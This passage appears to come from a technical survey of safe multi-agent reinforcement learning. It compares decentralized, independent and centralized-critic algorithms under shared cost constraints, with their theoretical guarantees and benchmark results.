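Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the turns with messages between neighbors. In their algorithm, Safe Dec-PG, every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, but only its own rewards and costs. The agents try to maximize their average reward, and each has its own limits, which depend on what the whole group does.

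Each agent stores a copy of the entire joint policy's parameters. In each iteration, it averages its copy with its neighbors' copies and then adjusts the result using an estimate of the gradient for the whole group. It also updates the Lagrange multipliers for its own limits, which it doesn't have to share. The messages are large because agents exchange full copies. If ten agents have policies with 10,000 parameters each, every copy contains 100,000 numbers.

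Safe Dec-PG comes within ε of a stationary point of the Lagrangian in a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. If every agent can communicate with every other, it becomes a centralized algorithm with the same exponent. Communicating only with neighbors therefore doesn't change how the number of iterations scales with ε, although the exponent doesn't show how much a sparse network slows the agents down.

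A stationary point is a weak target, however. It is a policy at which the gradient is zero, so it need not be an equilibrium. If the Lagrange multipliers can rise without limit, an exact stationary point must satisfy the constraints, because otherwise raising a multiplier would still increase the Lagrangian. But researchers often cap the multipliers in their proofs, as Chen and colleagues do, and then a stationary point can violate a constraint.

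The loading robots that must meet 90% of the time are an example. With a price cap of 10, direct calculation shows that there is a stationary point where each robot chooses bay 0 with probability 10/21. At this point, the robots meet only about half of the time, but neither can improve the priced objective by changing its own choice probabilities alone, and the price is already at its cap. Noisy learning would probably move the robots away from this unstable point, but a guarantee of stationarity doesn't rule the point out.

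### A common price

Agents can exchange much less information if they all respond to the same price. Tampubolon and Boche (2019), in *Semi-Decentralized Coordinated Online Learning for Continuous Games with Coupled Constraints*, study a coordinator that only broadcasts prices. Each player needs to know only its own contribution to the constraint. With suitable step sizes, the players converge to an equilibrium if their rewards are concave and the constraints are linear. A district could use this method with one meter at its connection to the grid.

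*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) applies a common penalty weight to Markov potential games. In each round, the agents find an approximate equilibrium for the current weight, using any algorithm for games without constraints, and the weight then changes according to the violation. The method doesn't require a safe starting policy. The result is a weighted mixed policy, in which the agents draw a past round at random, with later rounds more likely, and use the policies from that round.

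Feng and colleagues state that strong duality holds if each agent can always bring the group safely within the limit, whatever the others do. A small game that Alatur and colleagues published earlier contradicts this. Two agents each choose 1 or 2. They earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. Choosing 2 together has a cost of 1, and the average cost may be at most 1/2. Either agent can bring the cost down to zero by choosing 1, so the condition holds. Yet a joint controller can earn 3.5 by choosing each matching pair half the time, while independent agents can earn at most 3.09. The proof by Feng and colleagues assumes that the set of policies is convex, but the set of product policies, in which agents choose independently, isn't.

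The same game undermines their bound on the violation. Suppose that the agents always find the best equilibrium for the current price. They both choose 2 while the price is below 1, and both choose 1 when it is above 1. Once the price reaches 1, they flip back and forth like the loading robots and exceed the limit by 1/2 in every other round. Their average cost equals the limit, but the average violation is 1/4 and doesn't shrink with more rounds. Giving more weight to later rounds makes almost no difference. The guarantee can therefore hold only for the average cost over rounds, and not for the policy that the agents end up using:

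- If both agents draw the same round, they have about an even chance of getting a policy that exceeds the limit by 1/2.
- If each draws its own round, their average cost is only about 1/4, but they earn about 2.75. They could earn 3 by always choosing 1.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by never settling on one policy. The agents find an equilibrium for the current Lagrange multiplier, follow it for a fixed period, update the multiplier according to the costs they incurred, and repeat this indefinitely. The long-run average cost then stays within the limit with probability 1, and the changing policies together form an equilibrium. The proof doesn't require the game to have a potential function.

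In the two-action game, this lets the agents earn the joint controller's 3.5 on average, provided they always find the best equilibrium. They use the common price as a shared signal for when to switch. They still exceed the limit in every other period, which may be fine for an average power cap but not for a minimum distance between vehicles. The method also needs a solver that finds equilibria at every price. Das and colleagues give no bound on the time this takes, and finding even an approximate equilibrium is believed to be intractable for general games.

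*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to agents that each have their own limit, such as a resource budget, when staying within it also depends on the other agents' actions. Each agent updates its own multiplier from what it observes, so the agents don't need a shared one. They still have to reach an equilibrium together before each update, and a solver that finds the equilibrium for them could be a central coordinator. The method also doesn't suit the building district's cap, because no building observes the total.

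### Sharing only the cost

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the turns, the messages and the common price. All agents learn at the same time, and each sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. Every agent needs the common cost to estimate whether the group is within the limit. In the district, someone would have to tell every building the total consumption.

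The algorithm breaks the problem into a series of easier ones. In round $t$, the agents look for a better joint policy close to the current one, $\pi^{t}$:

$$\pi^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\Phi(\pi)-\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^{t}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^{t}\|^2+\beta\le d .$$

This is a proximal update, which penalizes the squared distance from the current policy. With a small enough step size η, the penalty turns a problem with many local solutions into one with a single best solution. The constraint includes the same penalty and a small safety margin β, which together define the regularized constraint set. Every policy in this set satisfies the original limit, and policies further from the current one must satisfy it with more room to spare. As the policy changes get smaller, the set approaches the original one, apart from the margin β.

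No agent can solve this problem alone, since none knows Φ or the others' policies. Each therefore takes many small steps using a switching gradient:

1. It estimates the group's cost from a batch of episodes.
2. If the cost plus β is below the limit, or above it by no more than a small tolerance, the agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward. Otherwise it adjusts its policy to lower the cost. The tolerance shrinks as the steps continue.
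3. In both cases it also moves part of the way back toward its policy at the start of the round.
4. After the last step, the agents pick one of the later policies that passed the cost check, at random, and start the next round from it.

In the district, all buildings would work on lowering their bills while total consumption was low enough, and cut consumption when it was too high. They would switch together because they would all see the same total. Jordan and colleagues note that the agents must also pick the same policy in the last step, so they need shared randomness, for example from a common seed. They must also all run the same algorithm, which the paper describes as a possible form of implicit coordination.

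The proof makes two assumptions about feasibility. The starting policy must be strictly safe, meaning that its cost is strictly below the limit. For every strictly safe policy, there must also be a policy whose cost, plus the penalty for its distance from that safe policy, is below the limit by at least a fixed margin. With exact gradients, the algorithm then needs a number of steps proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. If the agents estimate gradients from samples, they need about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples, from $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps each and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes per step. At least one of the policies along the way is guaranteed to be an ε-Nash equilibrium in expectation, but it may not be the last policy, which is the one the algorithm returns.

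Jordan and colleagues also ran two simulations. In one, groups of two, four and eight factories approximately met a minimum for total production. In the other, energy producers kept their total supply within a limit on average. Neither simulation included a centralized method for comparison, so they don't measure the gap between centralized and decentralized performance.

A newer algorithm by Jordan and Kamgarpour, in a paper they revised in February 2026, needs no shared randomness and keeps every policy within the limits during learning. Each player maximizes its own reward plus a term proportional to the logarithm of the slack, which is the distance left to the limit. This term falls toward minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, which pushes the players away from the limit. They also take smaller steps as they get closer to it. In a potential game, the players' separate steps add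 up to exactly one step of a centralized algorithm, so they do as well learning separately as they would with that algorithm, as long as every player knows the slack and its own exact gradients.

The players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. In a simulation, five players sent traffic through a network in which two links had capacity limits, and they never exceeded either limit. But the proof covers only games whose state doesn't change, and the players still need a safe start. The proof also assumes gradients without noise, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that learn from samples.

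The table lists the algorithms roughly from the most information exchanged to the least. Costs leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | What agents see or exchange | Who updates the multiplier | Constraint | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Full state, all actions, own rewards and costs, neighbors' policy copies | Each agent, for its own limits | Own average limits that depend on the group | Near a stationary point | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations |
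| Alatur and colleagues | Turns and a comparison of gains | No group multiplier | Common average limit | Feasible ε-Nash equilibrium | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples, or $\varepsilon^{-3}$ with a simulator |
| Das and colleagues | Common price and an equilibrium for it | The group, after each period | Common long-run average limit | Feasible in the long run, with changing policies | Depends on the solver |
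| Feng and colleagues | Common price and an equilibrium for it | The group, after each round | Common average limit | At best, limit met on average over rounds | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples |
| *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* | Own costs and an equilibrium for all prices | Each agent, for its own limits | Own limits that depend on the group | Feasible equilibrium with changing policies | Depends on the solver |
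| Jordan and colleagues | State, own actions and rewards, common cost, shared random index | No multiplier | Common average limit | One of the policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in expectation | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Own exact gradients, common slack | No multiplier | Common limits in games without states | All policies feasible, one an ε-Nash equilibrium | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds |

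### The price of learning independently

Jordan and colleagues compare their result with the best earlier bounds for Markov potential games, which lets readers separate the effect of learning independently on the bound from the effect of the constraint.

| Samples needed | No constraint | Shared constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ |
| Agents learn independently | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ |

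Learning without taking turns multiplies the bound by $\varepsilon^{-2}$, with or without a constraint. This is a factor of 100 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Feng and colleagues' bound of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ doesn't include this factor because they use a turn-taking algorithm to find the equilibrium in each round. With the fastest independent algorithm that Jordan and colleagues list, which needs $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ samples, the same calculation gives $\varepsilon^{-6.5}$.

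All of these figures are upper bounds, so fewer samples might be enough. The lower bound that Feng and colleagues cite for Markov games is only of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and applies to both kinds of learning. Better algorithms or proofs could therefore shrink the penalty or remove it.

For agents with conflicting interests, a coordinator may not make the problem tractable. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator that draws a joint action at random and tells each player only its own recommended action. Without coupled constraints, an algorithm can usually find recommendations that no player wants to deviate from in polynomial time. With coupled constraints, the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium without a mediator, and it probably has no efficient algorithm.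 This hardness result doesn't apply to a joint controller of a cooperative team, which has no incentives to satisfy and only has to solve a linear program.

None of the learning guarantees for average limits is enough for a hard rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each agent a list of allowed actions and checks the lists together to ensure that every possible combination is safe. The agents can then act separately without ever breaking the rule, but the lists can rule out good joint actions. If two robots share a doorway that only one can enter at a time, either can safely go while the other waits. But if both lists include "go", the robots may collide, so one list has to leave it out, and that robot must wait even when the other doesn't need the door.

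## The performance gap when there are no safety constraints

Knowing how much decentralization reduces reward without safety constraints helps in judging how much it harms safety. Most experiments on this question train the same agents with and without a centralized critic. With current methods, the centralized critic usually increases reward only a little. A joint controller, which also chooses the agents' actions in operation, increases it more on tasks where one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

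### What a centralized critic changes

The usual argument for a centralized critic is that it sees every agent's actions, so it can account for changes in their policies. An agent that learns alone treats the others as part of its environment. As they change their policies, the same action in the same situation brings different rewards, and the agent's past experience goes out of date.

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this benefit has a drawback. They use a small game in which two agents make breakfast. Agent 1 chooses cereal or pickles, and agent 2 chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. Suppose both agents still choose each option with equal probability.

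| Agent 1's choice | Centralized critic's estimate | Decentralized critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 3 with milk, 0 with vodka | 1.5 |
| Pickles | 0 with milk, 1 with vodka | 0.5 |

Agent 1 shifts its policy toward actions with high estimates. On average, both critics rate cereal above pickles by the same amount. But whenever agent 2 chooses vodka, the centralized critic rates pickles higher, so agent 1's updates keep changing direction. Agent 1 can't use this extra detail because it has to act without knowing what agent 2 will choose.

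Lyu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Once the critics have fully learned the values of the current policies, centralized and decentralized critics give the same expected policy update, but the centralized critic's updates vary at least as much as the decentralized critic's. This is because a decentralized critic has already averaged over what the other agents might do or observe, while with a centralized critic that averaging happens during policy learning, over many noisy updates.

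These proofs assume that critics keep up with changes in the agents' policies. In practice, policies change before the critics catch up, which is the problem a centralized critic is meant to solve. If agent 2 learns to choose milk 90% of the time, the average value of cereal rises to 2.7, so a decentralized critic that still estimates 1.5 is wrong, while the centralized critic's four values remain correct. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which decentralized critics give steadier updates but are more often out of date.

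In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, usually with 20 runs per method, centralized and decentralized critics did about equally well on most tasks, but the centralized critic was less reliable on several others. In one of the tasks where it was less reliable, two agents can listen for clues about which of two doors hides a treasure. They earn 20 if they open the right door together and lose 100 if they open different doors. With a centralized critic, the agents stopped listening and immediately opened a door they had settled on in training. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to policies that changed too erratically for the agents to coordinate after listening.

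A centralized critic also doesn't help agents take a risk that pays off only if they take it together. The standard illustration is the Climb Game, where both agents receive the reward shown:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.3 from A and 3.7 from C. A centralized critic soon learns that both agents choosing A is worth 11, but this value enters an update only when both happen to choose A. On average, the updates still lead away from A. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic ended up both choosing C, which is worth 5, while a joint controller always found the pair of actions worth 11.

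### Conflicting results on StarCraft

The best-known experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit with limited sight and the team has to defeat the game's built-in AI. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues tested independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 of its maps in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard learning algorithm that clips each update so that the policy can't change much at once. In IPPO, each critic receives only one agent's observations. MAPPO is the version with a centralized critic.

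IPPO clearly outperformed MAPPO on the hard maps. After 10 million steps, its median win rate was 80% on the corridor map, compared with 0% for MAPPO, and 60% on 6h_vs_8z, compared with 9% for MAPPO. The MAPPO scores came from another group's paper. However, when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own agents a critic with access to the full game state, those agents also did much worse on several hard maps.

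A year later, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result with a new algorithm, MA-Trace. They ran it on 14 maps with 10 seeds each. With a centralized critic, MA-Trace had a median win rate of at least 78% on 13 of the maps. On the other map it was 0%, because the agents had learned to keep their enemies alive and collect more reward for damaging them. The version with decentralized critics learned much more slowly and performed much worse. The paper gives learning curves for this comparison but no table of scores, so the gap is hard to quantify.

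They also collected later results for IPPO and MAPPO, which look very different from those of 2020:

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, later | MAPPO, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| 27m_vs_30m | | | 69% | 94% |
| Average of 14 maps | | | 92.8% | 95.9% |

In the later results, MAPPO never does worse than IPPO, but its average lead is only 3.1 percentage points. Without the 27m_vs_30m map, the lead falls to 1.4 points.

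MAPPO used a centralized critic both when it scored 0% on corridor in 2020 and when it later scored 100%, so centralization itself did not cause the earlier failure. The critic's input may be part of the explanation. When Zawalski and colleagues gave the MA-Trace critic the full state of the game instead of the agents' combined observations, MA-Trace learned much more slowly and often failed on corridor and 6h_vs_8z, the two maps where MAPPO had done badly. They have no firm explanation, but suspect that some of the information in the observations is hard for a critic to compute from the full state.

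The learning algorithm mattered more than the type of critic. COMA, an older method with a centralized critic, won 1% of battles on the map 5m_vs_6m, while IQL, an old independent method, won 49%. Neither won any battles on the hardest maps. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping from IPPO, it performed poorly on all six maps they tried, and a lower learning rate didn't make up for this. Clipping slows the changes each agent sees in its teammates' behavior, so it may reduce the moving-target problem without any central information.

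### Parameter sharing as hidden centralization

IPPO's agents were also not fully independent, because they shared one set of network weights for their policies and another for their critics. Each update therefore drew on the whole team's experience, even though each critic saw only one agent's observations at a time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that this weight sharing is the only way IPPO uses centralized training. In the building district, weight sharing would mean sending every building's records to one place and the same updated software back to all of them.

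When Zawalski and colleagues trained MA-Trace with separate networks instead of a shared policy network, it learned faster on some easy maps but failed completely on the hardest ones. Sharing had a bigger effect here than the centralized critic did in the later PPO results. Sharing may also explain part of the conflict between the two studies, because the decentralized version of MA-Trace gave each agent its own critic, while IPPO's agents shared one. But the studies also used different learning algorithms, and neither included an experiment that would separate these causes.

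The labels are still inconsistent. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) rules out any exchange of gradients or parameters during learning, even between neighbors, yet lists IPPO among fully decentralized methods. IPPO meets that condition only in implementations where agents don't share weights. Comparing MAPPO with an IPPO that does share weights measures only what the critic adds, not whatever the agents gain from pooling their experience.

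### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance loss against a near-optimal joint policy. It studies a system of four components that wear out. Each component has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or do nothing, but never knows its exact condition. The system works as long as at least *k* of the four components work. The agents share the costs of inspections, repairs and the risk of system failure. The problem is small enough for a planning algorithm to find the near-optimal policy.

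The table shows how far the cost of each learned policy exceeds the cost of that joint policy, using the best of 10 training runs. Off-policy methods reuse old experience, while PPO collects new experience for every update.

| Components that must work | Learned joint controller | PPO, centralized critic | PPO, decentralized critics | Off-policy, centralized critic | Off-policy, decentralized critics |
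|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 6.3% | 14.9% |

When all four components have to work, agents that choose separately lose almost nothing. When only one has to work, the seven such methods that Bhustali and colleagues tested lose 10.3% on average. All seven still beat the best simple maintenance rule, which costs 39% more than the near-optimal policy.

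With PPO, the type of critic hardly matters. The centralized critic does 1.2 percentage points better in the most redundant system and 1.5 points worse when two components must work. With the off-policy methods, it does 8.6 points better in the most redundant system. Bhustali and colleagues attribute the decentralized version's weak result to its reuse of old experience, but the version with a centralized critic also reuses old experience. A centralized critic therefore seems to help most when the experience is out of date, as the moving-target argument predicts. But all of these agents share parameters, so the table doesn't show how well fully independent learners would do.

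Giving agents more information during operation didn't close the gap either. One method gave every agent the estimated condition of all four components but let each choose its action separately. It still lost 6.8% in the most redundant system, about as much as agents that saw only their own component. With all the information and no constraint, separate agents could in principle match a joint controller, so this loss comes from learning. The method's best run maintained only one component, whereas the near-optimal policy maintains two. In a repeated Climb Game, the same method always settled on both agents choosing B, which is worth 7, while the joint controllers again found the outcome worth 11.

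Joint controllers don't always perform best. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, compared two joint controllers with several CTDE methods on 43 tasks, using 10 seeds per task. Their CTDE method, MAGPO, trains a joint policy as a guide but keeps it close to what separate agents can carry out. MAGPO beat the other CTDE methods on 32 tasks, and on 20 it also beat the joint controllers. A joint controller can do anything that separate agents can, so the joint controllers must have learned less well on those 20 tasks in the 20 million steps available.

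Keeping the guide close matters because agents that act separately, like the loading robots, can't copy a joint policy that relies on correlated random choices. In an example by Li and colleagues, agents that each learn to imitate such a policy on their own succeed only half the time.

Neither study tests fully independent learners, and recent benchmarks on harder tasks often leave them out too. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms, all of which use centralized training, on fully cooperative tasks with partial observations, including some where agents see only images. It found that many methods that lead on StarCraft can do worse than standard ones on these tasks. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept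 getting higher rewards, but the only task was a board game that mixes cooperation with competition.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO without shared parameters on 37 common benchmark tasks, with 10 seeds each, mainly to find out whether the tasks test agents' ability to deal with hidden information. Agents with memory did significantly better than agents that reacted only to their current observation on just 16 of the 37 tasks. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using only IPPO. If agents can succeed by reacting to their current observation, a small gap between IPPO and MAPPO doesn't show that independent learners can cope with hidden information. Memory also made no significant difference in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own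 cards, but Tessera and colleagues attributed this to the algorithms' failure to use memory well.

### Which tasks have a large gap

Redundancy is the best-supported predictor of the performance gap, and a simple case shows why. Suppose two components have failed, repairs cost 10 and 12, and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs both components, both agents should repair. If it needs only one, only the first agent should repair, for a total cost of 10. But while each agent in this second system repairs half the time, a repair by the first agent cuts the expected total cost from 56 to 16, and a repair by the second cuts it from 55 to 17. Both agents therefore start to repair more often, which is wasteful here but right in the system that needs both components. Bhustali and colleagues prove that VDN, which adds up a separate value for each agent, ends with both agents repairing in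 either system.

The size of the gap also depends on timing. The Climb Game is hard because both agents have to take the same risk at once. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft is easier because agents can react to each other as the battle unfolds, which turns one difficult joint decision into a series of simpler ones. A large gap is therefore more likely when agents have to commit simultaneously and a mismatch carries a large penalty.

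The evidence is mixed on how the number of agents affects the gap. Lyu and colleagues expect decentralized critics to be a better starting point in large teams, because a centralized critic's updates can become noisier with each added agent. But MAPPO, which uses a centralized critic, has a big advantage on only one StarCraft map, 27m_vs_30m, and that map has 27 agents, far more than most of the others.

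A shared limit can make agents depend on each other in the same way redundancy does. For example, a building under the district's power cap can safely draw more only if the other buildings draw less. Independent learning that works well without a constraint may therefore work much worse when the agents share one.

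## Experiments that remove global information from safe learning

Only a few experiments have run the same safe-learning algorithm with and without global information. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed comparison. In one task, removing global information from a standard algorithm nearly quadrupled constraint violation and reduced return, the total reward per episode, by 6%. But another algorithm that used only nearby information matched the return of the standard algorithm with global information and had about half its violation. How agents use local information seems to matter at least as much as the loss of global information.

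### How MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO learn

The standard algorithm is MAPPO-Lagrangian. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with a stricter algorithm, MACPO. Both use CTDE. The agents share one reward, but each has its own limits on average cost. An agent's cost at any step depends on its own action and the state, so other agents can affect that cost only by changing the state. In the paper's example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger the other cars at that moment, but the disrupted traffic can cause hazards for them soon afterwards.

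MAPPO-Lagrangian repeats a round of five steps:

1. The agents act on their own observations for a while and record the results.
2. A centralized critic, which sees the full state, estimates how much better each recorded joint action was than the average. Separate cost critics estimate how each agent's action affected its own costs.
3. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
4. The first agent changes its policy in a few small steps to raise the group's reward minus its own priced costs. After each step, its Lagrange multiplier moves with the estimated violation.
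5. The algorithm corrects the reward estimates for the first agent's new policy, and the next agent takes its turn. After the last turn, the critics learn from the recorded data.

The correction in step 5 reweights the recorded cases. If the first agent has become twice as likely to take a certain action, cases with that action count double for the second agent. This lets each agent respond to what its teammates have just learned. Like Alatur and colleagues' algorithm, taking turns needs some central coordination during training.

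MACPO keeps the critics and the turns but handles costs more strictly. Each agent computes the policy change that raises reward the most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. It then shrinks the change until the recorded data show both a higher reward and an acceptable cost. If that fails, it takes a step aimed only at lowering cost.

For an idealized version of these updates, Gu and colleagues prove that a group that starts within its limits stays within them and never loses reward. The proof rests on a bound on each agent's cost after all agents have changed their policies from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

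$$J_c^i(\bar\pi)\le J_c^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h).$$

Here $L^i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own change, and $D$ measures how far an agent's policy has moved. The sum acts as a shared limit on change, so if the first agent moves its policy a long way, the later ones have to move theirs less.

This budget is usually tiny. The factor ν equals $4\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A$ is the largest cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and $A$ = 1, it is about 39,600. If an agent's cost is 1 below its limit and its own change has no estimated effect, the whole group may change its policies by a total of only 0.000025 in that round. The practical algorithms therefore allow larger changes, and each agent checks only its own costs, so the guarantee no longer holds. Zheng and colleagues note that sampling errors and approximations also prevent neural-network versions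 of MACPO from guaranteeing constraint satisfaction in every run.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents. In the tasks with ant-like robots, each step adds 1 to the safety cost if the robot is less than 1.8 meters from a wall or has fallen over. With five seeds per method, both algorithms quickly brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. Three algorithms without constraint handling, including IPPO and MAPPO, often broke the limits. These results don't show what global information contributes to safety, because IPPO lacks both the centralized critic and the constraint. Measuring its contribution would require a constrained algorithm without global information, which Gu and colleagues didn't test.

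### Taking global information away

Ying and colleagues built such an algorithm and tested it on two tasks. In Pistonball, ten pistons in a row move up and down to roll a ball from right to left. A piston gets a reward when the ball above it moves left and a penalty twice as large when the ball moves right. There is also a cap on the sum of each piston's height over time.

The second task is wireless access. Twenty-five users on a grid receive data packets at random and try to send them through 16 access points before the packets expire. If two users send to the same access point at once, both fail, so some users have to hold back for the good of the group. Every transmission also counts toward the sender's own limit.

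They compared four methods:

- **MAPPO-Lagrangian** gives every agent access to global information.
- **Decentralized MAPPO-Lagrangian** gives each agent information only from its neighborhood. Each agent maximizes its own reward.
- **Decentralized aggregate MAPPO-Lagrangian** uses the same local information, but each agent maximizes the sum of the rewards in its neighborhood.
- **Their own method** also uses local information, and neighbors exchange value estimates and Lagrange multipliers during training.

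| Method | Pistonball return | Pistonball violation | Wireless return | Wireless violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 0.069 | 3.35 ± 0.13 | 0.400 |
| Decentralized | 41.1 ± 18.8 | 0.093 | 3.15 ± 0.61 | 1.576 |
| Decentralized aggregate | 48.2 ± 6.2 | 0.218 | 3.11 ± 0.67 | 1.189 |
| Ying and colleagues' method | 51.8 ± 1.3 | 0.049 | 3.37 ± 0.11 | 0.193 |

Violation has different units in the two tasks, height in one and transmissions in the other, so it makes sense to compare methods only within a task. Relative to MAPPO-Lagrangian, the differences are:

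| Method | Pistonball return | Pistonball violation | Wireless return | Wireless violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | −19% | +35% | −6% | +294% |
| Decentralized aggregate | −5% | +217% | −7% | +197% |
| Ying and colleagues' method | +2% | −29% | +1% | −52% |

In the wireless task, the safety gap is much larger than the performance gap for both decentralized variants. A designer who looked only at return would hardly notice the missing global information. The violation percentages for Pistonball warrant more caution because they are relative to a baseline close to zero.

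The returns are also noisy. Ying and colleagues ran three to six seeds for each setting. Even with six, none of the differences in return from MAPPO-Lagrangian is clearly larger than chance could produce, whether the ± figures are standard deviations or confidence intervals. They report no spread for violation, so the reliability of the fourfold increase is unknown. The spread in return is about three to nine times as large for the decentralized variants as for MAPPO-Lagrangian, so an engineer who trained such a system only once could end up with a policy far worse than the average.

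The constraints in this comparison apply to each agent separately and are not coupled. A piston can measure its own height, and a user can count its own transmissions. The agents depend on each other mainly through the reward. They could therefore check their limits without information about the group, so the extra violation probably comes from how they learned. In the first decentralized variant, for example, a user earns a reward only for its own packets, which gives it more reason to keep transmitting. When agents maximized their neighborhood's reward instead, violation fell by a quarter in the wireless task but more than doubled in Pistonball.

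The aggregate variant and Ying and colleagues' method both rely on local information, yet the variant's violation was about six times as high in the wireless task and more than four times as high in Pistonball. The rise from 0.400 to 1.576 is therefore a poor estimate of what agents must lose without global information. Ying and colleagues, who had a competing method, got this result by adapting an algorithm that wasn't designed for local information. They describe searching for good settings for their own algorithm, but it is unclear whether they tuned the variants as carefully.

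### Why nearby information can be enough

In Ying and colleagues' method, each agent sees the states of agents within the communication radius κ. During training, its critic uses the states and actions of the same neighborhood. The agent then sends its value estimates and multiplier to these neighbors and changes its policy to improve the neighborhood's total reward minus the neighborhood's constraint violations, weighted by the multipliers. It therefore takes its neighbors' limits into account, whereas an agent trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian is penalized only for violating its own.

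The multiplier is also proportional to the current violation, rather than building up over many rounds. If a limit conflicts with the reward, the agents need a positive multiplier to respect it, which requires some violation. The method therefore tends to settle slightly outside such a limit. A larger proportionality factor reduces this violation, but in Pistonball it also slightly reduced the reward.

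The case for ignoring distant agents rests on an assumption that influence decays with distance. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest change in the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state that agent $j$ can cause through its own state and action. It ranges from 0, for no influence, to 2, for complete control. With $d(i,j)$ for the number of links between the two agents, the assumption is that for some ω > 0 and every agent $i$,

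$$\sum_j e^{\omega d(i,j)}M_{ij}\le\chi<\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

The exponential factor gives distant agents a large weight, so the sum can stay small only if their influence is tiny. Ying and colleagues prove that leaving out everyone beyond κ then changes the gradient that an agent follows by at most a constant times

$$\frac{(1+\lambda_{\max})\,e^{-\omega\kappa}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest multiplier in the group. If $e^{-\omega}$ is 1/2, every additional link halves the bound, and a radius of 3 has one eighth of the bound at radius 0. Higher prices raise the bound, so agents may need a wider radius when their limits are hard to meet.

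With enough training, the method gets close to a stationary point, the same weak target as in Lu and colleagues' algorithm. The number of samples it needs is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, up to logarithmic factors. An additional error proportional to $e^{-2\omega\kappa}$ remains however long the agents train, and only a larger radius can reduce it.

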